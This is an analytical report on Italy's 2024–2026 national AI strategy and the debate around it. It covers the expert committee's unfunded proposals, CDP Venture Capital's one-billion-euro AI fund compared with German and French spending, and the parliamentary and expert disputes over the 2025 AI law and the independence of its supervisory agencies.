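# Reception and criticism of Italy's 2024–2026 AI strategy, coordinated by Gianluigi Greco

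## What the strategy proposed and what it left unfunded

A committee of experts wrote the Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024–2026 for the Italian government. It replaced a programme for 2022–2024 that three ministries had drawn up in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Italian researchers, companies, newspapers and opposition politicians have argued about the strategy since, often together with the national AI law of September 2025 and the one billion euros for AI announced in March 2024, which CDP Venture Capital (the venture investment arm of the state lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti) was to invest. Criticism of the law or the funding does not necessarily apply to the strategy.

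Gianluigi Greco, who coordinated the committee, is a professor of computer science at the University of Calabria and works on systems of autonomous agents. He was also president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA), a scientific society, during the committee's work. He has since become rector of his university, and his term ends in 2031, according to *Greco Gianluigi*, his profile at CRUI, the conference of Italian rectors.

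### The committee and its mandate

In July 2023 the government's interministerial committee for the digital transition decided to revise the old programme. A prime-ministerial decree of 13 October 2023 then created the expert committee to directly support Alessio Butti, the undersecretary responsible for technological innovation, according to a later decree (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026). The government introduced the members to the press in Rome on 9 November.

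The committee initially had thirteen members. *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), a press release from the government's Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), identifies twelve of them by a university or research post. They included Rita Cucchiara, an engineer at Modena; Maria Chiara Carrozza, then president of the National Research Council; Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta, a constitutional lawyer; and Paolo Benanti, who teaches at the Gregorian University and advised Pope Francis on AI. The thirteenth, Marco Camisani Calzolari, was a science communicator. No one is listed as representing a company. By the time the strategy's full text came out, the committee had a fourteenth member, Antonio Teti.

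AgID's decision (*Determinazione direttoriale*) of 7 November 2023 organised the committee's technical secretariat. It assigned nineteen people to prepare the committee's papers, including a final document for Butti by 31 January 2024, less than three months later. They received no fee or expenses, and the decision ruled out any new public spending on the secretariat.

The committee's role was advisory. AgID (2024) described the finished text as support for the government "in defining national legislation and strategies". Greco and his colleagues could recommend a fund but had no money to put in it, which affects how much of the later criticism can fairly be directed at them. The same arrangement continues under a new committee, again unpaid and led by Greco, which took office in June 2026 to update the strategy for 2026–2028, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo*, and whose mandate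 runs until 31 January 2027 at the latest.

AgID's *Strategia italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* appeared as a ten-point summary in April 2024 and in full on 22 July. The two versions differ in places, including in some numbers.

### Four areas and three enabling actions

The committee concluded that Italy does good AI research but makes little use of it. It ranked Italy seventh in the world for AI publications in 2022, with 3,261 papers, but found that only 15% of small and medium-sized firms had started an AI pilot project that year. Italy also had the European Union's lowest share of graduates in information and communication technology, at 1.5%.

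From there the committee derived 24 actions in four areas:

- **Research** (six actions): strengthen the existing network of AI centres, hire and keep researchers, build Italian models, and pay for interdisciplinary, high-risk and international projects.
- **Public administration** (six): write guidelines for adopting, buying and developing AI, run national projects to simplify services and speed up internal work, and train officials, partly through a new AI department in the national school of administration.
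- **Enterprises** (five): create "facilitators", local bodies that would bring small firms together with Italian software companies, then add project finance, joint laboratories with universities, help for start-ups and help with regulatory compliance.
- **Training** (seven): teach AI to schoolteachers and then pupils, put it into all university degrees including the non-scientific ones, keep the national doctorate in AI going, and retrain workers.

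Three further actions were meant to support the others. Action A.1 is a national register of datasets and models. Publicly funded projects would have to enter the data they used and the models they produced, under guidelines on who may see and reuse them, so that Italian companies and town councils could build on existing work. Action A.2 concerns communication networks, which the committee expected AI traffic to congest in the medium term.

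Most of the other actions depend on Action A.3. The committee wanted a Foundation for Artificial Intelligence, possibly under the direct control of the prime minister's office, to carry out the strategy and manage a dedicated fund. It would also run the register, control the facilitators, coordinate the assessment of small firms and start-ups that apply for money, certify companies' AI skills, and publish an annual forecast. It would monitor the whole plan and report on it each year using the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts answer a questionnaire over several rounds and revise their judgements as they see each other's reasons. Without the foundation, the strategy would have no body to manage its fund or monitor its progress.

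### What the text contains about money

The strategy includes no total budget and no costs for its actions, whether in the action sheets or in the chapters on the foundation and on monitoring.

The committee wrote about money in general terms. It called for a framework of financial resources to make the plan sustainable, in the form of the foundation's fund, which revenue from the plan's actions might later supplement. The April summary had promised a fund "adequate" to the plan. Neither version states the fund's initial amount or where the money would come from. For research, the committee asked for investment comparable to what other countries spend. For companies, it wanted a pool of finance combining ordinary loans, corporate venture capital, private equity and vouchers. It gave no figure for either.

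The text does contain sums in euros. All of them refer to something other than the strategy's own actions:

- €57.57 million for an existing tender, for a national platform to support primary health care;
- €500 million that Germany had set aside in 2024 for 150 new AI professorships;
- €500 million of German investment, in the passage on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models);
- €100 million of British investment in "safe" foundation models.

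The list does not include the billion, even though it was announced four months before the full text came out. The committee did not count that money towards its plan or explain how the two were related.

The monitoring chapter comes closest to explaining why the plan has no budget. In it, the committee distinguished three ways to judge a policy: whether it reaches its goals, what it costs to reach them, and whether the same money would have done more good elsewhere. The committee chose only the first, because the other two would require "giudizi di valore non strettamente attinenti alla strategia" (value judgements not strictly relevant to the strategy). Read literally, this explains only the choice of indicators, but it does show that the committee knowingly left costs out.

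The same chapter also lacks indicators and targets for individual actions. According to the committee, the document already had a quantitative indicator and a specific target value for every action, but the action sheets that AgID published contain only descriptions. The chapter names some indicators for whole areas, such as the number of non-computing degrees that teach AI, doctoral enrolments, AI adoption among small firms and the number of AI start-ups, but sets no targets for them.

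The summary that AgID released in April set targets of three national multimodal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text), at least three large projects in public administration, and co-financed scholarships for at least three more cycles of the national doctorate. The July action sheets omit the first two numbers. For the doctorate, the committee set a more demanding target of at least 40 scholarships a year for each of five linked programmes, or at least 200 a year in total. This is probably the closest any action comes to a costing, since a ministry could multiply 200 by the cost of a scholarship, though the committee did not do so.

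### Two actions without a price

The hiring plan, action R.2, responds to the coming end of funding from Italy's National Recovery and Resilience Plan (PNRR). Italy had used the plan, which temporary European Union funds pay for, to expand AI research. The main result was Future Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), a partnership of universities, research centres and companies with more than 350 researchers. Many of the people hired with PNRR money hold fixed-term posts. The committee warned that once the money ran out, the system would be "verosimilmente insostenibile" (probably unsustainable) on normal funding, and that the researchers Italy had just trained would leave.

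Its answer was an extraordinary hiring plan for universities, research bodies and companies. Universities would open tenure-track posts and professorships, recruit from abroad and absorb the best fixed-term researchers, and companies would get incentives to employ the rest. The plan follows sensibly from the diagnosis, but the committee did not say how many posts it wanted, by when, or who would pay the salaries after the first years, although a permanent post is a commitment of decades. Its only benchmark was Germany's €500 million for 150 chairs, for which it gave no reference. That is more than €3 million per chair, so the sum presumably covers far more than pay. It is also unclear whether this is the same €500 million that appears one page later under foundation models.

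That later passage belongs to action R.3, the design of Italian AI models. In the Italian text, the committee swapped two abbreviations, using "LMM" for large language models and "LLM" for large multimodal models. The official English version, AgID's *Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024-2026*, mistakenly has "Large Molecule Models" in the action's heading and "Large Molecule Manufacturers" in an overview table.

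The committee proposed a series of competitions, open to partnerships with private companies, to fund language and multimodal models built on Italian and other languages. It acknowledged that large private research centres increasingly dominate this field, with investments "spesso fuori scala per l'ecosistema italiano" (often out of scale for Italy). Still, it wrote that Italy could not withdraw from the field and had to become competitive within Europe.

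The strategy tried to reconcile these two statements through specialisation. The models would serve particular domains, such as public administration and health, and developers would look for techniques to make them smaller. Developers would also have to disclose training data, guard against invented content, protect authors' rights, mark AI-generated output, and assess the models' effects on society and the economy. An ethics committee would supervise each project, and a monitoring body could drop weaker projects between phases.

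This is a coherent research programme, and small models for narrow uses cost much less than general ones. Whether it would make Italy competitive depends on the amount of money, since the same description could fit very different programmes costing ten million euros or five hundred million. The earlier call for research investment on a par with other countries does not establish the amount, because the committee never said which countries or which kind of spending it meant.

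### The risks the committee named itself

The strategy lists six risks of the plan itself rather than of AI in general. Critics later raised several of them.

The first risk the committee described was inaction. It called Italy slow and historically resistant to information technology, and it expected timid policies to waste resources and make the country less competitive. It also counted merely buying foreign systems and building interfaces on top of them as inaction. That standard is hard to meet for a plan with no budget, since developing technology at home costs more at the outset than buying it.

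A closely related risk is cultural homogenisation, because most generative systems come from abroad and reproduce ideas and values that may not match Italian or European ones. Two more risks are social. The committee thought catastrophic forecasts about jobs were unreliable, but it expected new skills to displace old ones. It also feared that spending training money on scattered local projects could widen the gaps between regions and between people with and without digital skills.

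The committee warned Italy against adding "ulteriori sovrastrutture normative" (further layers of rules) to the European Union's AI Act, which would already come on top of existing rules on data, digital services and cybersecurity. It recommended guidelines and light procedures instead. It still wanted a new supervisory agency, partly to help companies deal with the privacy, competition, communications and financial authorities that already had a role. It insisted that this agency and the National Cybersecurity Agency be separate from and independent of each other. Parts of the chapter were out of date on the day of publication. It refers to the "attuali versioni" (current versions) of the AI Act, whose final text the EU had published some days before, although the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri later described the strategy as updated after the Act's approval.

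The last risk is ineffectiveness, the possibility that the strategy would miss its goals. The committee worried that AI policy is a "bersaglio mobile", a moving target, so even a careful plan can soon be obsolete, and that the government would have to manage many lines of action at once, with organisational and legal changes along the way. It did not list lack of money among its reasons. As remedies, it offered the proposed foundation, which would coordinate the work, and a monitoring system with an indicator and a target for every action. In July 2024 the foundation was still a proposal, and the strategy's text did not include the targets.

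## The one-billion-euro fund compared with French and German plans

On 12 March 2024, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni sent a video message to a conference in Rome that AgID and Butti's department had organised. Meloni (2024), in *President Meloni's video message to the event 'L'Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia'*, promised that CDP Venture Capital would help invest one billion euros in AI, partly through a new specialised fund and partly through existing ones. She thanked Greco's committee and said the government was using its work as a starting point, but she did not present the billion as a budget for that work. In the Italian Government's *Intervento di apertura*, the opening address at the same conference, the speaker (evidently Butti) treated a foundation with its own funds as something the government was still planning.

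Journalists mostly did not mention the existing funds. According to ANSA's *Meloni announces Italian AI law, 1 bn investment fund* (2024), CDP Venture Capital was creating a single one-billion-euro fund, and Pollina and Fonte of Reuters wrote of an "initial endowment" of one billion. The new fund turned out to be half that size.

In a memorandum to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, CDP Venture Capital described how Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, had joined the first two funding rounds of Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Those rounds raised about €105 million and €385 million, much of it from international investors. CDP Venture Capital wanted an AI fund that could do something similar for an Italian "champion". It planned to support about 20 proofs of concept and 15 startups through a technology hub, invest directly in 12 to 18 more startups,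 and pick two or three companies as possible champions. The Italian AI Fund would later have only slightly more money for all of this than Mistral raised in its first two rounds.

Agostino Scornajenchi, then chief executive of CDP Venture Capital, told the Rome conference that the billion would attract private money, but reports differ on how much. Pollina and Fonte, writing for Reuters, gave a further three billion euros, while Verdict (2024) and PYMNTS's *Italy Launches 1 Billion Euro Investment Fund to Boost AI Projects* gave two. The Italian online paper Terzogiornale quoted him as saying "altri due miliardi" (another two billion). Added to the fund's one billion, that makes three billion, which is probably the source of the Reuters figure.

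### The plan of April 2024

CDP Venture Capital (2024) gave the details on 8 April, in its business plan for 2024–2028. It divided the billion into three parts:

- €580 million for startups that apply AI in particular sectors;
- €300 million for mature companies ready to expand abroad and become "national champions";
- €120 million for technology transfer, which turns university research into businesses.

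The €1 billion comes to €200 million a year over five years, and not all of it is for AI. Pollina and Segreti reported in *Italian state lender to invest 1 billion euros in 5 years* that the sum also covered cybersecurity. CDP Venture Capital's page on the AI Fund, *Fondo Artificial Intelligence*, adds quantum technology.

The billion is one eighth of the €8 billion in CDP Venture Capital's plan. The €8 billion is a target for the total the company manages, which stood at about €3.5 billion in April 2024, although Pollina and Segreti described it as money to invest by 2028. The plan names seven priority sectors, counting AI and cybersecurity as one, so an eighth is slightly less than an equal share, even though the company described AI as central to its strategy.

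In its business plan, CDP Venture Capital also aimed to raise one billion euros from outside investors by 2028, for all seven sectors together. Scornajenchi's two billion is not a target in the plan. The two figures probably measure different things, since outsiders can either put money into the company's funds or invest alongside them in the same startup.

CDP Venture Capital planned to invest €200 million a year. That was two and a half times Italian venture investment in AI in 2022, which was about €80 million according to the memorandum to the Chamber. It was small compared with worldwide corporate investment in AI, which the committee put at $189 billion for the same year in the strategy that AgID published.

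### Where the money comes from and what it can buy

The billion euros came from money already set aside for startups, not from new public spending. Senato della Repubblica's *A.S. 1146* (2024), a note by the Senate's budget office on the government's AI bill, traces it to a venture capital support fund that parliament created in 2018. According to the government, the state had already transferred that fund's resources to CDP Venture Capital, and the treasury account held €1.77 billion. The budget office accepted this explanation. Any of this money that goes to AI is no longer available for other sectors.

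The one billion euros is also a maximum. CDP Venture Capital's annual report, *Relazione Finanziaria Annuale 2024*, refers to investments of "up to" one billion, and the AI law sets the same limit. When it announced a partnership with OpenAI in October 2024, CDP Venture Capital (2024) said that €500 million would go through the new AI Fund and another €500 million through co-investments with its other funds. *Italia*, the company's later paper on its AI investments, wrongly credits the European Union's AI Act with allocating the billion, which is Italian money.

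All of it is equity or quasi-equity, so CDP Venture Capital receives shares in a company, or claims that behave like shares, in return for its money. CDP Venture Capital's *Relazione Finanziaria Annuale 2025* explains that the company does not have to repay the money. The investor earns a return mainly by later selling its stake to another investor or on the stock market.

The fund buys shares in companies. A startup can spend the money on engineers, computers or training a model, but university departments, schools and town councils have no shares to sell. The billion therefore cannot pay for the permanent university posts in the strategy's hiring plan, doctoral scholarships, teacher training or AI projects in public offices. Of the strategy's four areas, it mainly fits enterprises, and within that area mostly the help for startups. Even if CDP Venture Capital spent the full amount, most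 of the strategy would still need other funding.

The €120 million for technology transfer is the part of the fund most closely connected to universities. Pollina and Segreti described it as mainly for university research projects, which could be mistaken for research grants. CDP Venture Capital's technology-transfer funds create companies from research results. A professor could get money to develop a promising prototype into a business, but not to hire a lecturer.

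### How much CDP Venture Capital has invested

The AI Fund began operating on 15 October 2024. None of its €500 million comes from private investors. A total of €450 million comes through a fund of the enterprise ministry. CDP Equity, another part of Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, subscribed the remaining €50 million in November 2025, on condition that the investors approve a change to the fund's rules in 2026.

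By 31 December 2025 the fund had called in €38 million, or 7.6% of its endowment. Venture funds collect money from their investors in stages, as they need it. The €38 million includes management fees and other costs, so the startups received less. The fund had invested in seven startups, five directly and two through a technology-transfer hub. Information technology accounted for 55% of the portfolio, industrial technology for 30% and financial technology for 15%.

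This is a slow start for a five-year plan. At an even pace the fund would spend about €100 million a year, but in its first fourteen and a half months it called in about a third of the amount needed for that pace. Such funds often start slowly. For example, CDP Venture Capital's Large Ventures Fund, which invests in more mature companies, had called in €143 million of its main €410 million after just over three years.

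The other half of the billion is harder to trace because the older funds invest in many fields, and CDP Venture Capital's report classifies their startups by industry, such as health or agriculture, not by whether they use AI. The company approved €763 million of investments in 2025 across all its funds, but that total is a poor measure of its AI investment.

The AI Fund also helps finance SophIA, a technology-transfer hub for AI and cybersecurity. The AI Fund and CDP Venture Capital's Technology Transfer fund set aside an initial €27.5 million for the hub, which aims to support more than 20 ventures over three years, according to Teleborsa's *CDP Venture Capital*. That averages at most about €1.4 million per venture, enough to get a small company started.

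The 2026 accounts will presumably not appear until 2027, so the end-2025 figures are the best measure of actual use. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Cdp Venture Capital* reported that the company agreed in June 2026 to invest jointly with Bpifrance in AI and other advanced technologies.

The fund's stated priorities are chips designed for AI, small language models for Italian companies, and industrial applications such as robots. The small models match the committee's preference for specialised models, so some of the money could serve the strategy's aims, although this does not make the fund part of the strategy.

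### German and French money

Germany's federal government has spent more on AI than Italy plans to invest through CDP Venture Capital, but mostly not as venture capital. The government told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that it invested €1.54 billion in AI across 2022 and 2023. That averages €770 million a year, almost four times the annual average of the Italian plan. The government could clearly assign €730 million of the total to research funding, €209 million to startups and small firms, and €182 million to infrastructure.

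German support for startups and small firms alone averaged about €105 million a year, roughly half of what Italy promised. The comparison is rough because the German figure may leave out public venture funds, and about a quarter of the German total did not fit any single category. It is also a comparison between German spending and an Italian promise, and the AI Fund's pace of spending so far is well below the German figure. Germany's biggest advantage appears to be in research funding, which the Italian billion was not designed to provide. Italy pays for AI research through other channels, including the PNRR.

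Germany has also been slow to spend the money it promised. In 2020 the government raised planned federal funding for its AI strategy from €3 billion to €5 billion. By May 2023 it had spent only €1.28 billion, according to the KI Bundesverband (2023), an association of German AI companies, which also complained of cuts in the draft budget for 2024. The government later told the Bundestag that it had used about €1.97 billion of the €3.5 billion in additional money for 2018–2025.

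The research ministry's own AI action plan is narrower. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then research minister, presented it in August 2023 and promised €1.6 billion over the parliamentary term, according to a Bundestag paper. This sum overlaps with the federal totals, so adding it to them would count some of the money twice.

Two French figures are easily confused. In March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion of public money for AI by 2022, roughly €300 million a year. Around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 he announced investment pledges of about €109 billion, most of it to come from private companies and foreign investors, largely for data centres. The €109 billion figure is therefore a poor measure of French state spending and an equally poor comparison for an Italian public fund, although it came up again in the parliamentary debate over the AI law.

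| Country and plan | Sum | Period | Source of money | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, the billion | Up to €1 billion | 2024–2028 | Public | Equity and quasi-equity |
| Italy, called in by the AI Fund | €38 million | October 2024 to December 2025 | Public | Equity, including fees |
| Germany, federal AI investment | €1.54 billion | 2022–2023 | Public | Mainly research funding, with business support and infrastructure |
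| Germany, research ministry's action plan | €1.6 billion | Parliamentary term that began in 2021 | Public | Mainly research, skills and computing |
| France, national AI strategy, first phase | €1.5 billion | 2018–2022 | Public | Mainly research and project funding |
| France, pledges around the Paris summit | About €109 billion | Announced in 2025, over several years | Mostly private and foreign | Company investment, largely in data centres |

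More recent figures cannot be used to compare 2026 budgets. The OECD's *AI Action Plan* (2026), a June entry in the organisation's policy database, still lists over €1.6 billion for Germany "in the current legislative period", but this is the sum that Stark-Watzinger promised in 2023, during the previous parliament. The June agreement between Bpifrance and CDP Venture Capital concerns joint investments, not a French AI budget.

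### The strategy's own German comparison

The committee cited €500 million of German money twice in the strategy, once for 150 new AI professorships and once for foundation models. Neither description matches what the German government announced.

Germany's research ministry expected to spend a total of nearly €500 million on AI research and innovation in 2024, according to Science|Business' *Germany promises huge boost in artificial intelligence research funding and European coordination* (2023). This covered supercomputers, training, research groups led by women and the 150 professorships, so the professorships can have cost only part of it. They may not have been planned for 2024 at all. Regensburger Nachrichten's *KI in Schulen* reports that the German government told parliament it had already helped to create 150 additional AI professorships in previous years.

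The government's figures for 2022 and 2023 support the same conclusion. Members of parliament had asked it to list its support for companies, infrastructure, research and professorships separately. Its answer gives the first three and then a fourth item of €28 million, presumably for the professorships. Even if that amount covers only some of them, it is far below €500 million.

The foundation-model figure probably comes from the same annual total, though the strategy gives no reference to confirm this. If it does, the committee counted one budget twice, each time for a purpose that could have received only part of it. The mistake does not undermine the case for hiring researchers, but the hiring plan has no usable cost benchmark as a result. An Italian ministry that budgeted from the committee's figure would badly overestimate what Germany paid for its professorships.

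### Too small to matter?

The agencies reported the announcement neutrally, but Terzogiornale ridiculed it, joking that three billion euros was about what China and the United States spent on mineral water in their research centres. It also noted that Adolfo Urso, the enterprise minister, was absent from the launch, even though the AI Fund's money comes mainly through his ministry. The strategy was not yet public, so the article was about Meloni's announcement and the fund.

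Terzogiornale argued that leadership in AI requires practically unlimited money, military demand and tens of thousands of highly skilled people. It said that Italy had none of these, and that forty years of failed computing policy had shown that national champions made no sense. It also argued that Mistral, which CDP Venture Capital took as its model, had become little more than a Microsoft affiliate within months. The paper instead wanted a European effort of around €500 billion to build on open-source models and adapt them to new uses. Italy could contribute its museums, archives and artistic heritage.

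The argument is partly persuasive, because €300 million for mature companies, spread over five years and several firms, cannot produce a rival to OpenAI, which had already raised $12.3 billion according to CDP Venture Capital's own memorandum. The verdict on Mistral is less convincing, because the company had just raised €490 million from a range of investors. Terzogiornale also dismissed any strategy without thousands of billions of euros behind it, but €500 billion would fall short of that too. Its European plan could work with less only because adapting open models is much cheaper than building the largest ones from scratch. Italian startups can adapt open models as well, and €580 million would fund a lot of that work.

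The government had already conceded much of the point about scale. In the opening address, the speaker acknowledged that excelling in AI markets takes huge financial resources "che come sistema Paese non abbiamo" (which we as a country do not have), and he proposed specialised applications and cooperation with the large foreign companies. This aim is more modest than the talk of national champions and better suited to the size of the fund.

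The government also answered that public money attracts private money, and Meloni called the billion a "multiplier". CDP Venture Capital's record gives this some support, since its 2025 report puts the leverage effect at about two for its main direct investments and about three for its investments in other funds. Results vary widely by company. CDP Venture Capital supplied about €5 million of the €48 million in the latest round of Axelera AI, a Netherlands-based chip company with an Italian founder, but was the only investor in the latest round of Altilia, an Italian company that automates business processes.

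Leverage figures also do not prove that private investors came because of the public money. Some would have invested anyway, and the state cannot take credit for their investment. The effect of public money is especially hard to check in Italy, where CDP Venture Capital takes part, directly or indirectly, in more than half of all venture rounds.

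## The dispute in Parliament over money and independent oversight

The Italian cabinet approved a bill on AI in April 2024, and Parliament took almost seventeen months to turn it into law. The Senate passed an amended version on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies amended it again in June and approved it by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions, according to *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a dossier by the centre-left Partito Democratico (Democratic Party). Because of the Chamber's changes, the bill went back to the Senate for a final vote on 17 September.

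The opposition's two main complaints were that the bill brought no new money and that it put AI under the supervision of agencies that answer to the government. Both were about the law and its billion euros rather than Greco's document, although the law also decided what would happen to several of the committee's proposals.

### What the law took from the strategy

In *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*, an October 2025 interview in the newspaper Il Giornale, Astorri quoted Butti as saying that the committee's work had entered the bill "in buona parte" (in good part). Butti did not say which ideas he meant.

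Some provisions of the law resemble the strategy. The prime minister's office must now keep a national AI strategy up to date, a committee of ministers must approve it at least every two years, and Parliament must receive a monitoring report every year. The law also requires the government to write decrees on AI training in schools, universities and the professions. Another provision rules out any obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, which is close to the committee's warning against further layers of rules. However, Parliament added this provision to the government's original bill, and the Democratic Party counts it among its own successful amendments.

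People who move to Italy can get a tax break that exempts half of their earnings up to €600,000 a year, and the law extends it to those who have done AI research. But the budget office of the Senato della Repubblica reported in June 2024 that, according to the government, these researchers already qualified, so the change probably makes little difference.

Other proposals are missing from the bill. In Senato della Repubblica's *287a Seduta pubblica* (2025), the transcript of the March debate, the two senators presenting the bill went through it article by article and mentioned no hiring plan for universities, no register of datasets and models, and no foundation. The committee had also advised creating a new supervisory agency, separate from the National Cybersecurity Agency. The law creates no new agency and instead makes the cybersecurity agency and AgID the two national AI authorities.

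"In good part" is therefore generous. The law included principles and training but left out most of the actions that needed public money or a new institution.

### A billion euros without new spending

The law contains a financial-neutrality clause, so ministries and agencies must carry it out with their existing staff and money. It also authorises equity and quasi-equity investments of up to one billion euros in companies. The two provisions are compatible because the second only permits the use of money that CDP Venture Capital already held.

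This is the same billion that Meloni announced in March 2024. The budget office of the Senato della Repubblica did not link the two explicitly, but the amount, the investor and the two routes for the money (new specialised funds and co-investment by existing ones) all match. The treasury account that funds the investments also held too little for two separate billions.

AI companies have to share the money with companies in other fields. The original bill also covered cybersecurity, quantum computing, telecommunications and the technologies that make these possible. The telecommunications category covered 5G and its successors, mobile edge computing (processing data close to the user's device), open software architectures, Web 3 and signal processing. The bill reserved no minimum share for AI, so a 5G company could in principle receive money without developing any AI. Elena Murelli of the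 League, one of the governing parties, said in March 2025 that an amendment by her party had made the list of sectors more precise, but the four main fields remained.

The law directly allocates one small sum, €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026, for AI experiments in the foreign ministry's services. The government assumed four projects at about €75,000 a year each and took the money from an existing reserve.

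### The opposition's case on money

The Democratic Party argued that the government was presenting old money as new. Antonio Nicita told the Senate in March that the billion came from sums set aside in earlier parliaments. In September, Lorenzo Basso said that the bill did not allocate a single euro. He compared the billion to Mussolini's tanks, a reference to the story that the dictator moved the same equipment around to make it look as if he had more. The bill's only allocation was €300,000 for the foreign ministry, which also came out of existing funds.

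In its dossier, the Partito Democratico compared the bill with the 100 billion euros that France had supposedly made available for AI, a figure made up mostly of private and foreign pledges. Its point about local government is stronger, since the bill's billion euros cannot go to town councils. The party wrote that almost a third of southern municipalities were in or close to financial default and could hardly introduce AI without extra money or staff.

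Luigi Nave of the Five Star Movement repeated the French figure in the September debate recorded in Senato della Repubblica's *342a Seduta pubblica* (2025). He argued that Italy would end up buying finished systems from abroad, a danger the committee had also described in the strategy. He added that high energy prices could hold back Italian AI however much the government invested.

Tino Magni of the Greens and Left Alliance complained that the government was giving companies no strong signal to invest, and that fewer than 5% of them were doing so. Susanna Camusso, a Democratic senator, had put the figure at 4.7% of companies with more than ten employees, according to CNEL, a public advisory body on the economy and labour.

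Marco Lombardo of Azione, a small centrist party, asked whether the government expected thanks for one billion when China was investing 200 billion. He also worried about delay, because companies were waiting for the implementing decrees to find out how they could use AI, while Parliament had spent the time on general principles.

Italia Viva, another centrist party, disagreed with the rest of the opposition about what to do. Dafne Musolino made the usual complaint that the bill gave the health service and the civil courts new tasks without funding them. But Enrico Borghi objected to the enterprise ministry acting as an investor at all, and Silvia Fregolent criticised other opposition parties for amendments that she thought showed fear of the technology.

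### How the majority replied

Licia Ronzulli of Forza Italia called the comparison with China senseless, because China has 1.4 billion people and a GDP of almost 18,000 billion, against Italy's 60 million people and 2,300 billion. She also thought that China had invested 11 billion, not the 200 billion Lombardo gave. Ignoring currencies, Ronzulli's figures put China's investment at about 0.06% of its GDP, fairly close to Italy's share of about 0.04%. Lombardo's figure puts China's share above 1%.

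Ronzulli and Basso also disagreed about Japan. Ronzulli said it had invested one billion, just like Italy, while Basso put Japanese funding at 10,000 billion yen, or about 65 billion dollars. They were almost certainly referring to different programmes. Comparing totals does not answer the complaint that Italy's billion was not new money.

Andrea De Priamo of Brothers of Italy, Meloni's party, answered that the present government had put in this billion and its predecessors had not. The government did reserve the money for AI and the other listed technologies, but the money comes from a fund that an earlier parliament set up.

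Some supporters of the bill also wanted more. Nino Germanà of the League said small companies were not adopting AI because they lacked resources and faced too much bureaucracy. He asked for tax credits, technical advice and public help desks, which the billion euros cannot finance.

Butti represented the government in both Senate debates and waived his right to reply each time. In the interview with Astorri three weeks after the final vote, he said that the money would go mainly to Italian start-ups and help create a national champion. He also said the government was considering a guarantee fund for AI, similar to the one for small and medium-sized companies. A guarantee fund covers part of a lender's losses, so it could help an ordinary manufacturer borrow money to buy AI systems. That would fill a gap in what the billion covers, but Butti described it only as an idea that ministers still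 had to discuss.

### Workers

The bill requires employers to respect workers' dignity and privacy when they use AI, and it creates an observatory to monitor AI's effects on the labour market. The Partito Democratico therefore overstated its criticism when it wrote in its dossier that protection of workers was completely absent from the bill.

In March, Camusso criticised the majority for rejecting amendments that would have given unions a role, including a place for unions and employers in the observatory. She gave the example of a hiring system that learns from past decisions to treat union membership as a disadvantage, a bias that unions would have good reason to look for.

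Among the other parties, Nave called for a ban on dismissals by algorithm and for money to retrain workers. Magni proposed a working week of 30 to 35 hours without a pay cut, so that workers would share in the gains from automation. Ronzulli replied that the bill already provided for continuous training, monitoring and protection against discrimination, and De Priamo said that in the United States AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed. Neither reply addressed the exclusion of the unions, and Butti did not discuss workers in his interview.

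### Supervisors close to the government

The Democratic Party and Azione both wanted an independent authority to supervise AI. Nicita argued that citizens needed a supervisor that did not depend on the government of the day. Lombardo objected to agencies whose leaders the government appoints. Orfeo Mazzella of the Five Star Movement made a similar case by telling the Senate a long story in which Parliament created an independent AI observatory, then revealing that it had been a dream.

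Magni and Borghi focused on other gaps in public control. The Chamber had deleted a rule that AI systems for public use must run on servers in Italy, and Magni accused a nationalist government of handing control to foreigners. The Democrats had also opposed the rule as too broad, but they wanted special protection for strategic data instead, which the Senate also rejected. Borghi criticised the law's exemption for defence and security bodies.

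De Priamo defended the choice of the two agencies in March. He argued that it complied with the AI Act and made it easier to coordinate supervision with the national strategy, and that the agencies were "per definizione e per norma" (by definition and by law) free and independent in their work. An agency can coordinate policy with ministers and still decide individual cases independently, but whether it does depends on who appoints its leaders, who can remove them and who controls its budget. De Priamo did not discuss any of these conditions.

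Butti told Astorri that using two agencies within the prime minister's office had been a political choice, made because AgID already worked on AI in public administration and the other agency on cybersecurity. He said Spain had done something similar, but with an agency created for the purpose. The Spanish model is closer to what the committee had recommended.

The original bill also gave the cybersecurity agency seats on the governing bodies of the funds that would invest the billion. The agency would therefore help govern investments in the kind of companies it supervises, which strengthens the case for a separate authority.

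In June 2024 the Italian Senate's budget office asked for evidence that the two agencies could handle their new tasks with existing staff and resources, since the government had only asserted that they could. The office noted that AgID had an uncommitted surplus of €29.5 million at the end of 2023. That could pay for some equipment or outside help, but a one-off surplus is a poor basis for hiring permanent inspectors.

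### The draft decree of 2026

The same questions came up when the government drafted a decree to apply the AI Act in Italy and define the agencies' powers. Teresa Numerico, a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre University, criticised the draft before the Chamber's transport committee on 21 July 2026, arguing that AgID and the cybersecurity agency lacked the autonomy from government that the AI Act requires (Numerico, 2026, *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421*). She said the problem would be worst when they inspected public bodies, including the executive, which determines their composition.

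Numerico also objected to dividing the work between two agencies. Under the draft, AgID is the notifying authority, which oversees the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems, while the cybersecurity agency leads on market surveillance and acts as Italy's contact point. Both would have similar powers of inspection, and she predicted conflicts between them and lawsuits from companies facing penalties. She wanted one autonomous agency. The AI Act allows countries to divide these roles, so this objection is mainly practical. Her criticism that the agencies lack independence is more serious, although she acknowledged that Italy's AI law had already designated them.

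The draft has its own financial-neutrality clause. Numerico called it one of the decree's sorest points, because the agencies would have to run supervision, training and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new AI systems) at almost no cost. She warned that unfunded sandboxes might mainly give companies a chance to lobby. The draft makes one exception, providing some money for education about social media and AI.

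The draft gives employees the right to an understandable explanation from a human of a decision that affects them, including any part AI played in it. Numerico thought this too weak and argued that employers should not use data collected for everyday work to discipline or dismiss people.

### What became of the proposed foundation

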